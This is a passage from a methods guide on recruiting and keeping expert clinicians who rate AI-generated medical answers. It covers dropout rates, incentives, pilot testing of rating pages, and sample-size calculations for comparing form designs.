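| 2 | 154 | −6.1% |
| 3 | 139 | −9.7% |
| 4 | 141 | +1.4% |
| 5 | 106 | −24.8% |
| 6 | 121 | +14.2% |
| 7 | 117 | −3.3% |
| 8 | 103 | −12.0% |
| 9 | 99 | −3.9% |
| 10 | 98 | −1.0% |

There are nine steps between the first case and the tenth, so the average loss per step is

1 − (98/164)^(1/9) = 5.6%.

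The average does not show the sudden drop at case 5, where 106 students remained. A steady loss of 5.6% would have left about 130. An organiser who sees such a drop should look at that case, and at what else happened that week, before shortening the whole review.

This is not a true retention curve, because a true one can never rise. The questionnaires were anonymous, and some students must have skipped one case and evaluated a later one. To draw a true curve, the organiser has to track each reviewer by a code number and record the last case they completed. Reviewers who are still working, or whose assignment was shorter, should count only at the steps they have had a chance to reach.

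Losses were steeper in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026), which asked 29 physicians and medical students in Portugal to try DR. INFO, an AI assistant, on five working days. Each day, they rated how much it had helped them save time and make better decisions. Daily entries fell from 27 to 20, 17, 14 and 12, an average loss of 18% per day. Participants rated the tool after a day's use rather than individual answers, and some skipped a day and came back.

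In both studies, time passed between ratings, so the step from one rating to the next is more like a break between batches than a move between cases in the same sitting. The plan for 45 answers has five batches, with four breaks between them. The average number of batches per reviewer who starts is the sum of the fractions still taking part in each batch. If 5.6% of the remaining reviewers drop out at each break, for example, the average is 1 + 0.944 + 0.891 + 0.841 + 0.794, or about 4.5 batches.

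| Loss at each break | Answers judged per starter | Starters needed for 900 assignments | Starters who finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| 5.6% | 40 | 23 | 18 |
| 18% | 31 | 29 | 13 |

### When strict reviewers leave

Recruiting extra reviewers at the start makes up for the number of judgments lost when people quit, but it doesn't replace the views of those who left. Suppose ten reviewers judge two systems on a scale from 1 to 5. Six are lenient and give each system an average of 4. The other four are strict and give System A a 2, because it often omits warnings, and System B a 3. Checking for omissions takes effort, and three of the strict reviewers quit after the first batch.

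| Who is scoring | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten reviewers | 3.20 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| The seven who stay | 3.71 | 3.86 | 0.14 |

After some reviewers leave, both systems seem to improve, although their answers are no better than before. Giving every reviewer answers from both systems keeps the departures from favouring one system just because its answers came later. But the measured gap between the systems still shrinks, because the reviewers who left were the ones who noticed the difference.

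The organiser can check for this by comparing the first-batch scores of reviewers who stayed and reviewers who left. In the example, the leavers gave System A an average of 2.00 and the stayers gave it 3.71. The organiser can also plot the stayers' scores separately over all five batches. If their average stays level while the whole panel's average rises, the rise comes from departures.

Once the organiser knows that strict reviewers left, weighting the remaining reviewers' scores can correct some of the error. Counting the one remaining strict reviewer four times would bring System A's average back to 3.20. But the result would then depend heavily on one person, so inviting other strict reviewers is safer.

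In the DR. INFO pilot, Corga da Silva and colleagues compared the daily ratings of people who completed the final form with those of people who didn't. Completers rated time saved at 4.40 on average, and non-completers rated it at 4.12. The difference was not significant (p = 0.672), but with groups of only 15 and 13, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The researchers also found no significant change in ratings over the five days, but that test covered only the ten people who made an entry every day. Among everyone who responded, the average rating for time saved rose only from 4.26 to 4.33, while the standard deviation fell from 1.02 to 0.65. The spread may have narrowed because the least satisfied people stopped responding, or because the remaining users came to similar opinions.

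The final form asked how likely people were to recommend DR. INFO, from 0 to 10. The recommendation score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. Of the 16 people who responded, 13 chose 9 or 10 and nobody chose 6 or less, so the score was 81.2. If the 13 people who didn't respond had all chosen 7 or 8, the score would have been 44.8. If they had all chosen 6 or less, it would have been 0. The researchers deserve credit for publishing these lower scores, especially because several of the researchers work for the company that makes DR. INFO.

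The same calculation works for missing cases. ClinicalKey AI's reviewers rated 94.4% of the 426 answers they evaluated as helpful, or about 402. The share for all 614 answers could be anywhere from 65% to 96%, depending on how many of the 188 unevaluated answers were helpful. The lower figure is very unlikely, but readers can't judge how unlikely without knowing why the evaluations are missing. The publisher Elsevier, which makes ClinicalKey AI, also recruited the 41 reviewers, as Evans (2025) explains in *AI Evaluation in Clinical Decision Support*.

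These checks on scores can't cover people who leave before the first case, like the 72 in Brazil. The organiser has only what those people entered when they consented. Asking a few questions at that point about profession, years of experience and opinion of AI would let the organiser see whether the people who never began differed from those who did. The sign-up form could also include one very short answer to rate, so that the organiser has a score from every volunteer. This would make signing up harder, though, so the organiser should drop it if fewer people consent.

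### Payment and reminders

Most trials of methods for recruiting physicians involve surveys that take only a few minutes, so their results are a reasonable guide to who will open an invitation but a poor guide to who will return for a fifth batch.

Turnbull and colleagues invited 1,850 intensive care physicians to their survey and offered a randomly chosen half, approximately, a gift card. They let the physicians choose its value, up to $50, and mentioned in the invitation that the money came from a student's limited budget. The offer raised the response rate from 33.2% to 39.2% and cut the typical response time from 6.6 days to 0.8. Of the 314 physicians in that group who completed the survey, only 111 took a card, but 89 of them took the full $50.

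The cards cost $4,855. The six-point rise is about 48 extra responses, or roughly $100 each, though the margin of error runs from about $60 to $400. The invitation promised cards only to the first 100 respondents, so the trial can't separate the effect of the money from that of scarcity.

A less attractive reward may not raise response rates. In *Incentive and Reminder Strategies to Improve Response Rate for Internet-Based Physician Surveys*, Cook, Wittich and colleagues (2016) offered some physicians a book worth about $10 and sent some a reminder on paper. Neither made a significant difference. *Increasing response rates from physicians in oncology research* lists similar trials from 2000 to 2010, which had mixed results.

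| What researchers tested on physicians | Response with it | Response without it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift card of up to $50 | 39.2% | 33.2% | Turnbull and colleagues |
| Book worth about $10 | 11.6% | 10.7% | Cook and colleagues |
| Letter or postcard as a reminder | 10.1% | 9.0% | Cook and colleagues |
| Payment in advance instead of afterwards | 71.5% | 56% | *Increasing response rates from physicians in oncology research* |
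| Entry in a lottery | 41.2% | 34.8% | *Increasing response rates from physicians in oncology research* |
| Promise of a donation | 84.3% | 93.7% | *Increasing response rates from physicians in oncology research* |

Promising a donation lowered the response rate. A lottery worked better than no incentive, but small guaranteed payments may work better than a lottery. Ziegenfuss and colleagues cite a survey of nurse practitioners and physician assistants in which a guaranteed $5 produced a response rate 19.5 percentage points higher than a chance to win $100.

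Email reminders cost almost nothing. Cook and colleagues sent physicians six over two months, and more responses arrived after each one. They didn't randomly vary the number of emails, so some of those physicians might have responded anyway. Of the 451 physicians who answered at least one question, only 336 completed the survey, which the invitation said would take seven minutes. An organiser should also remind people who have started, as Perrier and colleagues did, and include a link to the case where each person stopped.

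Offering busy doctors money or a shorter questionnaire may not persuade them to respond. In *Maximising response from GPs to questionnaire surveys*, 23.1% of family doctors sent a shortened questionnaire returned it, compared with 21.0% of those sent the standard one. An incentive didn't help either. Of the 74 doctors who declined and gave a reason, 69 said they had too little time and five said the questionnaire was too long. Many of these doctors may have decided not to take part before they looked at its length.

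### Stating the time and booking the first sitting

Perrier and colleagues told physicians to allow 30 to 45 minutes, but those who finished in one session averaged about 22 minutes. The researchers decided to state 25 minutes in the next invitation. The shorter estimate should make the request more attractive, but they hadn't yet tested it.

Pooled trials don't show that quoting a shorter time brings in more people. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires* found that the odds of a response to an electronic questionnaire were 1.25 times as high when researchers gave a longer time estimate. The margin of error was 0.96 to 1.64, so the difference could be chance. These trials covered many kinds of people, and most of the evidence described earlier suggests that shorter estimates bring in more people.

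In the same work, giving a deadline raised the odds of a response by 18%. If 20% of people would respond without a deadline, about 23% would respond with one. Using the word "survey" in the subject line lowered the odds by 19%.

Booking a session for the review means that reviewers don't have to find a free evening before a deadline. On 29 April 2026, six clinicians judged 12 AI answers about hip replacement for *Patient-Perceived and Record-Based Concordance of AI-Generated Perioperative Information After Total Hip Arthroplasty*. Each worked alone in a separate room for 30 minutes, and all six finished. They gave each answer a score and a yes/no verdict on safety, and wrote comments.

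People who already know the work are also easier to recruit. In *An external peer review instrument for Korean Medicine clinical practice guideline drafts*, all ten invited experts had reviewed such guidelines before, and all ten took part without dropping out. However, they were judging a new checklist for reviewers, not AI answers, and only one round was needed. Ten willing experts may also think more alike than a panel recruited by email, so the organiser may get higher participation but a narrower range of opinions.

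None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers to a booked sitting or an open link. But the Brazilian study lost most of its volunteers between consent and the first evaluation, so an organiser could reasonably have reviewers do their first case at the end of the training call, while someone is there to help if the page confuses them.

### Rewards for several hours of work

Reviewers who spend three hours judging answers should be paid more than a small gift card. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* reports paying six Rwandan clinicians about $9.17 for each AI answer they judged. Bologna and colleagues paid their freelance physicians $25 an hour, which at the physicians' average speed was about $1.66 for each answer they rated as a whole. The two panels worked in different countries and used different forms, so the figures don't show which kind of payment works better.

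Payment per case rewards speed. At $10 per case, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each earns $300 an hour, and one who spends eight minutes earns $75. Hourly payment removes that incentive, but at $150 an hour, the quick reviewer's cases cost $5 each and the slower reviewer's cost $20. The organiser must also measure working time, which is difficult when a reviewer leaves the page open to answer the phone.

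A fixed fee per batch is a workable compromise. The organiser can base the fee on how long a batch typically takes in a trial, and pay after each batch so that a reviewer who stops after three is still paid for them. The organiser can also plant errors to catch reviewers who rush, but should never pay a bonus for agreeing with the majority, since that would penalise a reviewer who notices something the others missed.

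Other rewards have less evidence behind them:

- **Education credit.** Many doctors need credits to keep their licence or certification, and Perrier and colleagues considered offering them. But Cook and colleagues cite a study in which free credit lowered the response to an online survey.
- **Feedback.** Offering people the results raised the odds of a response to electronic questionnaires by 36% in *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*. In a review, the organiser should wait until a reviewer has finished before showing how the others scored, or the later judgments will no longer be independent.
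- **Public credit.** For *Meropenem/Vaborbactam and Cefiderocol as Combination or Monotherapy*, a survey on treating resistant infections, physicians received no reward except a listing as collaborators. There was no comparison group, so its effect is unknown.
- **Authorship.** Co-authors have a strong reason to finish, especially if they help design the form. They may also want the study to succeed, which is a problem if its success depends on the AI doing well. Medical journals generally expect authors to help write or revise the paper, so judging cases is not enough by itself.

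The organiser can privately thank reviewers who want to stay anonymous. If the panel is small, a public list of reviewers would also reveal who called a particular company's answers dangerous.

### Usable judgments per expert invited

A high completion rate can hide a poor review, and so can a high standard of judging if only three people meet it. *Usable judgments per expert invited* combines participation and quality in one number:

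usable judgments per expert invited = share who start × cases judged per starter × share of judgments that are usable.

The organiser should count only one main question per case. Otherwise, a form with ten questions would do better than a form with three just because it has more questions.

The review needs a written rule for which judgments are "usable" before it begins. For example, a judgment could count if the reviewer answered the main question, opened the source where the form required it and caught an obvious error planted in the same batch. Like the rule for removing reviewers, this rule should not depend on whether the reviewer agreed with the others.

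The number of returned forms can overstate how many people answered. In *Triadic relations in healthcare*, a survey of physicians' opinions on AI, 366 of 2,444 physicians (15%) returned their forms, but 47 of those forms were blank, so only 13% gave any answers.

The invented figures below compare the two extreme forms from the beginning of this reference with a three-question form. Each batch has 12 cases.

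| | Thumbs up or down | Three questions | Check every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts invited | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Experts who start | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Cases judged per starter | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Share of judgments that are usable | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Usable judgments per expert invited | 1.92 | 2.40 | 0.57 |

The three questions yield the most usable judgments, although the thumbs form gets higher participation and the full check gives better quality. With slightly different figures, the thumbs form could have yielded the most. An organiser who needs to find every dangerous answer might still choose the full check and invite four times as many people.

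Before quality checks, the Brazilian study had received 198 evaluations from 1,111 invitations, or 0.18 per invitation. That is low partly because most reviewers had only about three cases. If the same 5.6% of invited experts started the 45-answer plan and judged 40 answers each on average, each invitation would yield about 2.2 judgments. The 900 assignments would then require about 400 invitations, or 450 if one judgment in ten failed the checks. Fewer people would probably agree to three hours of work than to three cases, so 450 invitations may be too few.

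Undeliverable emails also affect the completion rate. Perrier and colleagues sent 1,750 emails, but 436 never arrived. The 56 physicians who finished were 4.3% of those who received an invitation but only 3.2% of the mailing list. Comparing two forms is fairer with the 4.3% figure, but the number of addresses to buy depends on the 3.2% figure.

The total number of judgments doesn't show how the work was divided among reviewers. One enthusiastic reviewer who judges 200 cases adds as much to the total as 20 reviewers who judge ten each, but provides only one person's opinion. The organiser should therefore also report how many reviewers contributed and what share of the judgments came from the most active one.

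## Testing the page and comparing two designs

The previous section compared the three forms using invented figures. To get real ones, an organiser has to watch a few reviewers use the form and then, with enough reviewers, compare two versions.

### Watching a few people work

A *pilot* is a small trial of the review before full recruitment. It can follow four steps:

1. Ask about five people from the panel's profession to judge three or four cases while the organiser watches in silence.
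2. Write down every place where someone scrolls back, overlooks a definition or reads a question in an unintended way.
3. Fix the faults, starting with those that affected the most people.
4. Try again with five new people, since the first five already know where everything is.

Helping someone who struggles with the page hides its faults, though it is hard to stay silent. When Mertsiotaki and colleagues watched people use their rating page at Fraunhofer, some found the definitions only after the experimenter told them where to look, so nobody could learn whether they would have found them alone.

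Five people are enough to reveal common faults. If a fault affects one reviewer in three, the chance that at least one of five will run into it is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. For a fault that affects one in ten, the chance is only 41%, and a second round of five raises it to 65%.

Notes from an invented pilot of the fever form might look like this:

| What the organiser sees | Likely cause | Change to try |
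|---|---|---|
| Dr Osei scrolls up to reread the answer before each question | The questions push the answer off the screen | Keep the answer visible beside the questions |
| Dr Lin marks an answer incomplete for leaving out ibuprofen | The definition of "incomplete" is behind a link that Dr Lin never opened | Print the definition under the question |
| Dr Brandt counts the missing warning signs under harm as well as under omissions | The harm question doesn't stress that it covers only the advice given | Add "Ignore anything the answer leaves out" |

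Misreadings are easier to notice when reviewers think aloud. Talking slows reviewers down, though, so the organiser should time a separate group working in silence.

A designer can find some faults before any reviewer sees the page. Calò, Penkert and Mahamood (2025), in *Lessons from a User Experience Evaluation of NLP Interfaces*, asked three usability experts to inspect four pages that researchers had used to collect ratings of computer-written text. The experts found required questions that weren't marked as required, questionable default answers, no way back to the instructions and no progress bar. They often disagreed about how well a page met each design principle (alpha 0.339), so a second inspector will probably notice faults the first missed. Nobody tested whether fixing these faults improved the ratings.

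The pilot should use real AI answers, because they can reveal gaps in the criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts and lay people wrote criteria after reading only the request to the AI. Each person then saw three answers and could revise the criteria or add new ones. An organiser can do the same with a list of required points for the fever question.

Organisers with many professionals available can run a much larger pilot. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) describes a Microsoft pilot in which 107 finance professionals tried the review form before the researchers recruited another 304. The page showed three AI answers side by side. People picked the best one for content, for formatting and overall, then wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. The researchers also tried versions in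 which people commented on all three answers or gave each a number. They aimed for less than five minutes per question and typically less than 30 minutes per person.

### The Fraunhofer page before and after

Mertsiotaki and colleagues watched the 20 people in Popp and colleagues' comparison of methods, and then redesigned the page for five-point ratings. The scrolling on the original page annoyed everyone who used it. To see a definition, people had to hold the pointer over a small "i" icon and wait, and clicking the icon sent them to the top of the page. Many people also ignored the comment boxes. Across all four methods, participants filled in 66 boxes, or 18.3%, often only after a reminder.

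| Part of the page | First version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Source text and AI text | Scrolled out of view | Side by side and always visible, in lines of up to 60 characters |
| Definitions | Appeared when the pointer rested on an icon | Folded out when people clicked the name of the quality |
| Rating scales | One below another, each with its own labels | One grid, with every step labelled from disagree to agree |
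| Instructions | On the rating pages | Also on an introductory page, with an example and all the definitions |
| Comment box | Invited comments of any kind | Asked people to explain their decision |
| Page length | | About half the original |

Five new people then rated the same eight texts on the redesigned page.

| Result | First version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|
| Average words of comment per person | 52 | 177 |
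| Middle ratings, out of 400 | 59 | 33 |
| Average time on the eight rating pages | 22 minutes | 36 minutes |
| ICC | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The new comment box was the clearest success. People wrote more than three times as much as the first group, even though the experimenters had often reminded that group to write. All but one of the new participants read the introductory page thoroughly, and none complained about finding or reading the texts. The definitions improved less. Three people opened the fold-outs without help, but two still had trouble finding them. Another person struggled to pick the intended option once the grid's labels scrolled out of view.

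The researchers report that the redesign added 16 minutes. However, they give the first version's total as "20:64", an impossible time, and the averages for the eight pages add up to a difference of nearly 14 minutes, not 16. Individual times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes for the first version and 15 for the second. With five people in each group, the margin of error is about 19 minutes either way, so the redesign may not have slowed people down.

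If it did, writing was probably not the only reason. The new group wrote 125 more words on average, or only nine words a minute over 14 minutes, so they must also have spent time thinking or reading. Mertsiotaki and colleagues suggest that the new page led people to think more carefully. More careful thinking may be worth the extra time in a supervised office, but at the same rate a batch of 12 cases would take a volunteer 20 minutes longer.

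### Testing the claim of better consistency

Mertsiotaki and colleagues take the rise in the ICC from 0.965 to 0.975 as a sign that the redesign made ratings more accurate. This is very weak evidence. They report the same 95% interval, from −0.18 to 0.26, for both ICCs, and it contains neither value. The interval may belong to another calculation, such as the average difference between ratings, but that would still leave both ICCs without a margin of error.

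Both figures are also high in part because almost anyone would rate the three nonsense texts far below the other five, whatever page they used. That leaves so little disagreement to remove that one unusual participant could easily account for a change of 0.01.

The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions of the page; they tested the second version later on a different group. They didn't choose either group for expertise in the subject of the texts. The new labels alone could explain the drop in middle ratings, and some of the missing 3s may have been the right score. Even a real rise in agreement would not show that the ratings had become more accurate.

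The study is much more useful as an example of a pilot. The researchers watched people work, found a broken icon and a page that was too long, and fixed both. An organiser can justify keeping the answer on the screen without calculating an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

### Where to put definitions

Experiments on web surveys of the public suggest that fold-out definitions are a poor choice. Conrad, Couper and colleagues (2006), in *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys*, asked people how much they ate of various foods and nutrients, and randomly varied what they had to do to see a definition. When people only had to move the pointer over a word, 36.5% saw at least one definition, compared with 8.9% when they had to click once and 6.5% when they had to click twice.

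For six of the eight terms, people who saw a definition with surprising information answered differently from those who saw an unsurprising one, so many must have read the definition, though some may have moved the pointer over a word by accident. The Fraunhofer icon was slow and partly broken, so a link may still have been an improvement there.

People also seldom look up words they think they know. In another experiment in the same paper, 89% of the definitions people requested were for technical terms such as "polyunsaturated fatty acid". But ordinary words could be just as misleading. In the survey, "vegetables" included French fries and potato chips. "Complete" and "safe" are also ordinary words, so Dr Lin has no reason to suspect that an answer can leave out ibuprofen and still count as complete.

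The simplest remedy is to print the definition with the question. *Increasing Respondents' Use of Definitions in Web Surveys* reports that people consulted definitions more when the definitions were always visible than when seeing them required moving the pointer. They used longer definitions no less than short ones. People who first did exercises meant to encourage them to use definitions requested fewer, so training reviewers to look things up may not help. A page with three questions has room to display every definition, though a page with ten would be cluttered.

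### Grids, lists and separate pages

The Fraunhofer grid saved space, but separate questions have mostly worked better in survey experiments. Vehovar, Couper and Čehovin (2023), in *Alternative Layouts for Grid Questions in PC and Mobile Web Surveys*, compared a grid with four alternatives in a survey of 4,644 people, and recommend listing the questions one by one on computers as well as phones. Čehovin and Vehovar (2023), in *Grid Questions in PC & Smartphone Surveys*, found that grids led people to skip more questions and do more *straightlining* (giving the same response to every question in a set) than questions listed down a single page. *Grid and Item-by-Item Formats in PC and Mobile Web Surveys* also reports more straightlining and lower validity in grids.

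How people read a grid may explain part of this. Neuert, Roßmann and Silber (2023) found that people paid more attention to the question and the scale labels when questions were shown separately than in a large grid. In a grid, people often referred to neighbouring questions before answering. A reviewer who has just given a 5 for correctness could therefore be drawn towards a 5 for completeness in the next row, which would strengthen the halo effect.

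The evidence on giving each question its own page is mixed. In Čehovin and Vehovar's survey, separate pages took about 50% longer and more people quit. In a follow-up with 1,546 people and fewer questions of this kind, separate pages took only 10% longer, and the difference in quitting was no longer significant. In two large studies of volunteers, Nosek, Sriram and Umansky (*Presenting Survey Items One at a Time Compared to All at Once*, 2012) found that people who saw one question at a time finished faster, left fewer questions unanswered and were no more likely to quit.

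Respondents in these surveys didn't have to keep a 200-word AI answer in mind. If each question had its own page, the answer would have to appear again on every page, and a long list of questions on one page would push it off the screen. For a form with three questions, it makes sense to keep the answer fixed on the left and list the questions on the right, each with its own definition and labelled options. This layout doesn't fit on a phone, so the invitation should ask reviewers to use a computer.

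### Small rounds at the Mayo Clinic

A pilot can change the questions in a review as well as the look of the page. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes a review at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, in which clinicians compared an AI's replies to prostate cancer patients with the replies that staff had sent. Before they graded the full set, two of the clinicians tried the method on small samples and discussed the results with colleagues.

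| Round | Material | How clinicians judged it | What they changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 pairs of replies | Two clinicians picked the better reply in each pair, knowing which was the AI's | Hid the source, scored each reply from 1 to 5, wrote a rubric and asked how much editing a reply needed |
| Second | 15 other pairs | The same two scored each reply separately | Revised the rubric, replaced conciseness with clarity and trustworthiness with empathy, and asked how long a reply would take to write |
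| Final | 157 pairs, or 314 replies | Three clinicians scored every reply, a fourth reviewed 41 of them and a fifth reviewed two | |

The clinicians themselves asked for blinding, although it meant more work. They had found the pairs hard to compare because the AI and the staff often focused on different parts of a patient's message. A senior clinician suggested the question about editing, pointing out that the AI was there to save staff time.

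The second round showed that "correctness" was still ambiguous. One reply suggested a drug that wasn't wrong, but one of the clinicians would normally have recommended another. Reviewers can't tell from the word "correct" whether such a reply should lose points, so the rubric has to specify it.

The clinicians felt unable to judge how far a patient would trust a reply, so after some debate they replaced trustworthiness with empathy. That doesn't remove the difficulty, since empathy is also for patients to judge. In the final round, agreement was lowest on empathy (alpha 0.53) and highest on correctness (0.81).

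The ICC for correctness rose from 0.50 in the first round to 0.69 in the second, while agreement on the other qualities was poor to moderate. The rise may have little to do with the rubric, because in the second round the clinicians judged different cases, scored replies instead of comparing them, no longer saw the source and had more practice. Each figure is based on only about 30 judgments per clinician, so the margin of error is roughly 0.2 either way and the rise could also be due to chance.

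The high agreement on correctness in the final round is more encouraging, but the clinicians seem to have drawn the pilot pairs from the set they graded at the end. If so, two of the three had already seen 30 of the pairs with the AI's replies identified, and had discussed the pilot results with the third. An organiser should keep pilot cases out of the main review, or at least report the results without them.

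The paper also leaves some details unclear. It gives the number of pairs as 157 in the text and 158 in a table, and it reports agreement on empathy for a round in which, according to the same table, clinicians scored trustworthiness. An earlier report on the project, *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), describes the final grading differently. There, two junior doctors graded everything, and more senior doctors stepped in only when the two disagreed. The AI did better than the staff on both clarity and empathy, whereas in the 2026 paper the staff did better on clarity. Publishing the criteria, reviewers and results of every round would let readers trace such differences.

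Despite these gaps, the small rounds almost certainly saved work. The clinicians dropped a method after 30 pairs, and one of them said, "I wouldn't want to regrade everything after finishing it." Repeated meetings take up a lot of time for a larger panel, but two or three reviewers can settle the criteria for everyone else.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A pilot can show that people struggle with a page, but to show that a new page is better, the organiser needs similar people to judge the same cases on both pages at the same time. They can do this in two ways.

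The first is to assign each reviewer to one version at random. This is the only good way to test attrition, because a reviewer who quits after using both pages may have quit because of either one. The organiser should assign the same number of reviewers to each version. *Web survey design paging versus scrolling* describes a student survey in which only a tenth of the 10,000 respondents used one version and the rest used the other. The imbalance hardly mattered with so many people. But if an organiser divided 160 reviewers into groups of 16 and 144, the comparison would be only as precise as one with 29 in each group.

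The second way is to have every reviewer use both versions in alternating batches, as Bologna and colleagues did for whole answers and single sentences. Each person's speed and strictness then affect both versions equally. The order matters, because people get faster with practice and may remember on the second page a definition they read on the first. Different cases could also favour one version. Four groups of five reviewers can balance both order and cases:

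| Group | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Page A, cases 1–9 | Page B, cases 10–18 |
| 2 | Page B, cases 1–9 | Page A, cases 10–18 |
| 3 | Page A, cases 10–18 | Page B, cases 1–9 |
| 4 | Page B, cases 10–18 | Page A, cases 1–9 |

Ten reviewers judge each case on page A and ten on page B, and nobody sees a case twice. In *An Experiment Comparing Grids and Item-by-Item Formats in Web Surveys*, Revilla, Toninelli and Ochoa (2016) had people answer twice and included groups that used the same version both times. Such groups help separate the effect of switching versions from the effect of answering again, but a panel of 20 is too small to spare reviewers for them.

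The two pages should differ in only one respect if the organiser wants to know what caused a result. The Fraunhofer redesign changed so much at once that it can't show which change mattered. YouGov's *The impact of grid format questions on survey responses* describes a way to test two changes at once. Researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups, which answered either 6 or 12 questions, shown either in a grid or one per screen. Comparing the groups shows the effect of each change and whether that effect depends on the other change. An organiser who only wants to choose between an old page and a new one can change everything together, as long as the report doesn't attribute the result to any single change.

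Before the comparison starts, the organiser should write down which result will decide it. Time, completion, agreement, planted errors caught and usable judgments per expert invited are all reasonable choices. Picking the most flattering result afterwards makes it more likely that a chance difference will decide the comparison. If an organiser tests ten unrelated results on two equally good pages, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

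The plan should also say which reviewers each measure includes. The completion rate must include everyone assigned to a page, even people who never opened it. Comparisons of agreement need a check on who dropped out, because if page B drives away careless reviewers, those who remain may agree more closely even though the page didn't improve anyone's judgment.

### How many reviewers a comparison needs

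Suppose 60% of reviewers finish on the old page, and the organiser hopes that the new one will raise this to 80%. The number of reviewers needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates. The 7.85 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. Here the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04, or about 80 reviewers per version. The number rises steeply for smaller improvements.

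| Completion on the new page, compared with 60% on the old | Reviewers per version |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 30 |
| 80% | about 80 |
| 70% | about 350 |

Two groups of 80 require 160 volunteers. At the 12.1% consent rate in the Brazilian study, the organiser would have to invite about 1,300 people.

With the panel of 20 used in earlier examples, each page would have ten reviewers. Even if the new page really raised completion from 60% to 80%, it would have a 22% chance of getting no more finishers than the old one. Large surveys face the same problem when few people quit. In *Grouping of Items in Mobile Web Questionnaires*, almost a third fewer people quit when all 30 questions were on one page than when there were five per page, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the quit rates were 9% and 6%, for example, a reliable test would need about 1,200 people per version.

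A small panel can test time much more easily, because every reviewer can use both pages. Suppose the organiser wants to detect a difference of one minute per case. The useful figure is how much the difference between the pages varies from reviewer to reviewer. If its standard deviation is also one minute, the number of reviewers needed is

n = 7.85 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)² = 7.85,

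or about ten after an allowance for the small sample. If separate groups used the two pages, differences in people's natural speed would get in the way. With a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes between reviewers, the organiser would need about 35 people per version.

Comparing agreement reliably takes enough cases as well as enough reviewers. To reliably detect a rise in the ICC from 0.50 to 0.69, the Mayo Clinic researchers would have needed about 180 replies under each method, with two clinicians judging each reply. Those 720 judgments would fit within the planned 900 assignments. The organiser should spread the judgments across the whole panel, because a result from two people may not apply to others.

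An organiser who runs several reviews a year can still learn about attrition by randomly assigning volunteers to the same two pages in each review. Four reviews with 40 volunteers each would supply the 160 people needed, as long as the organiser compares the pages within each review before combining the results. Otherwise, a review with unusually dull cases could make one page look worse than it is.
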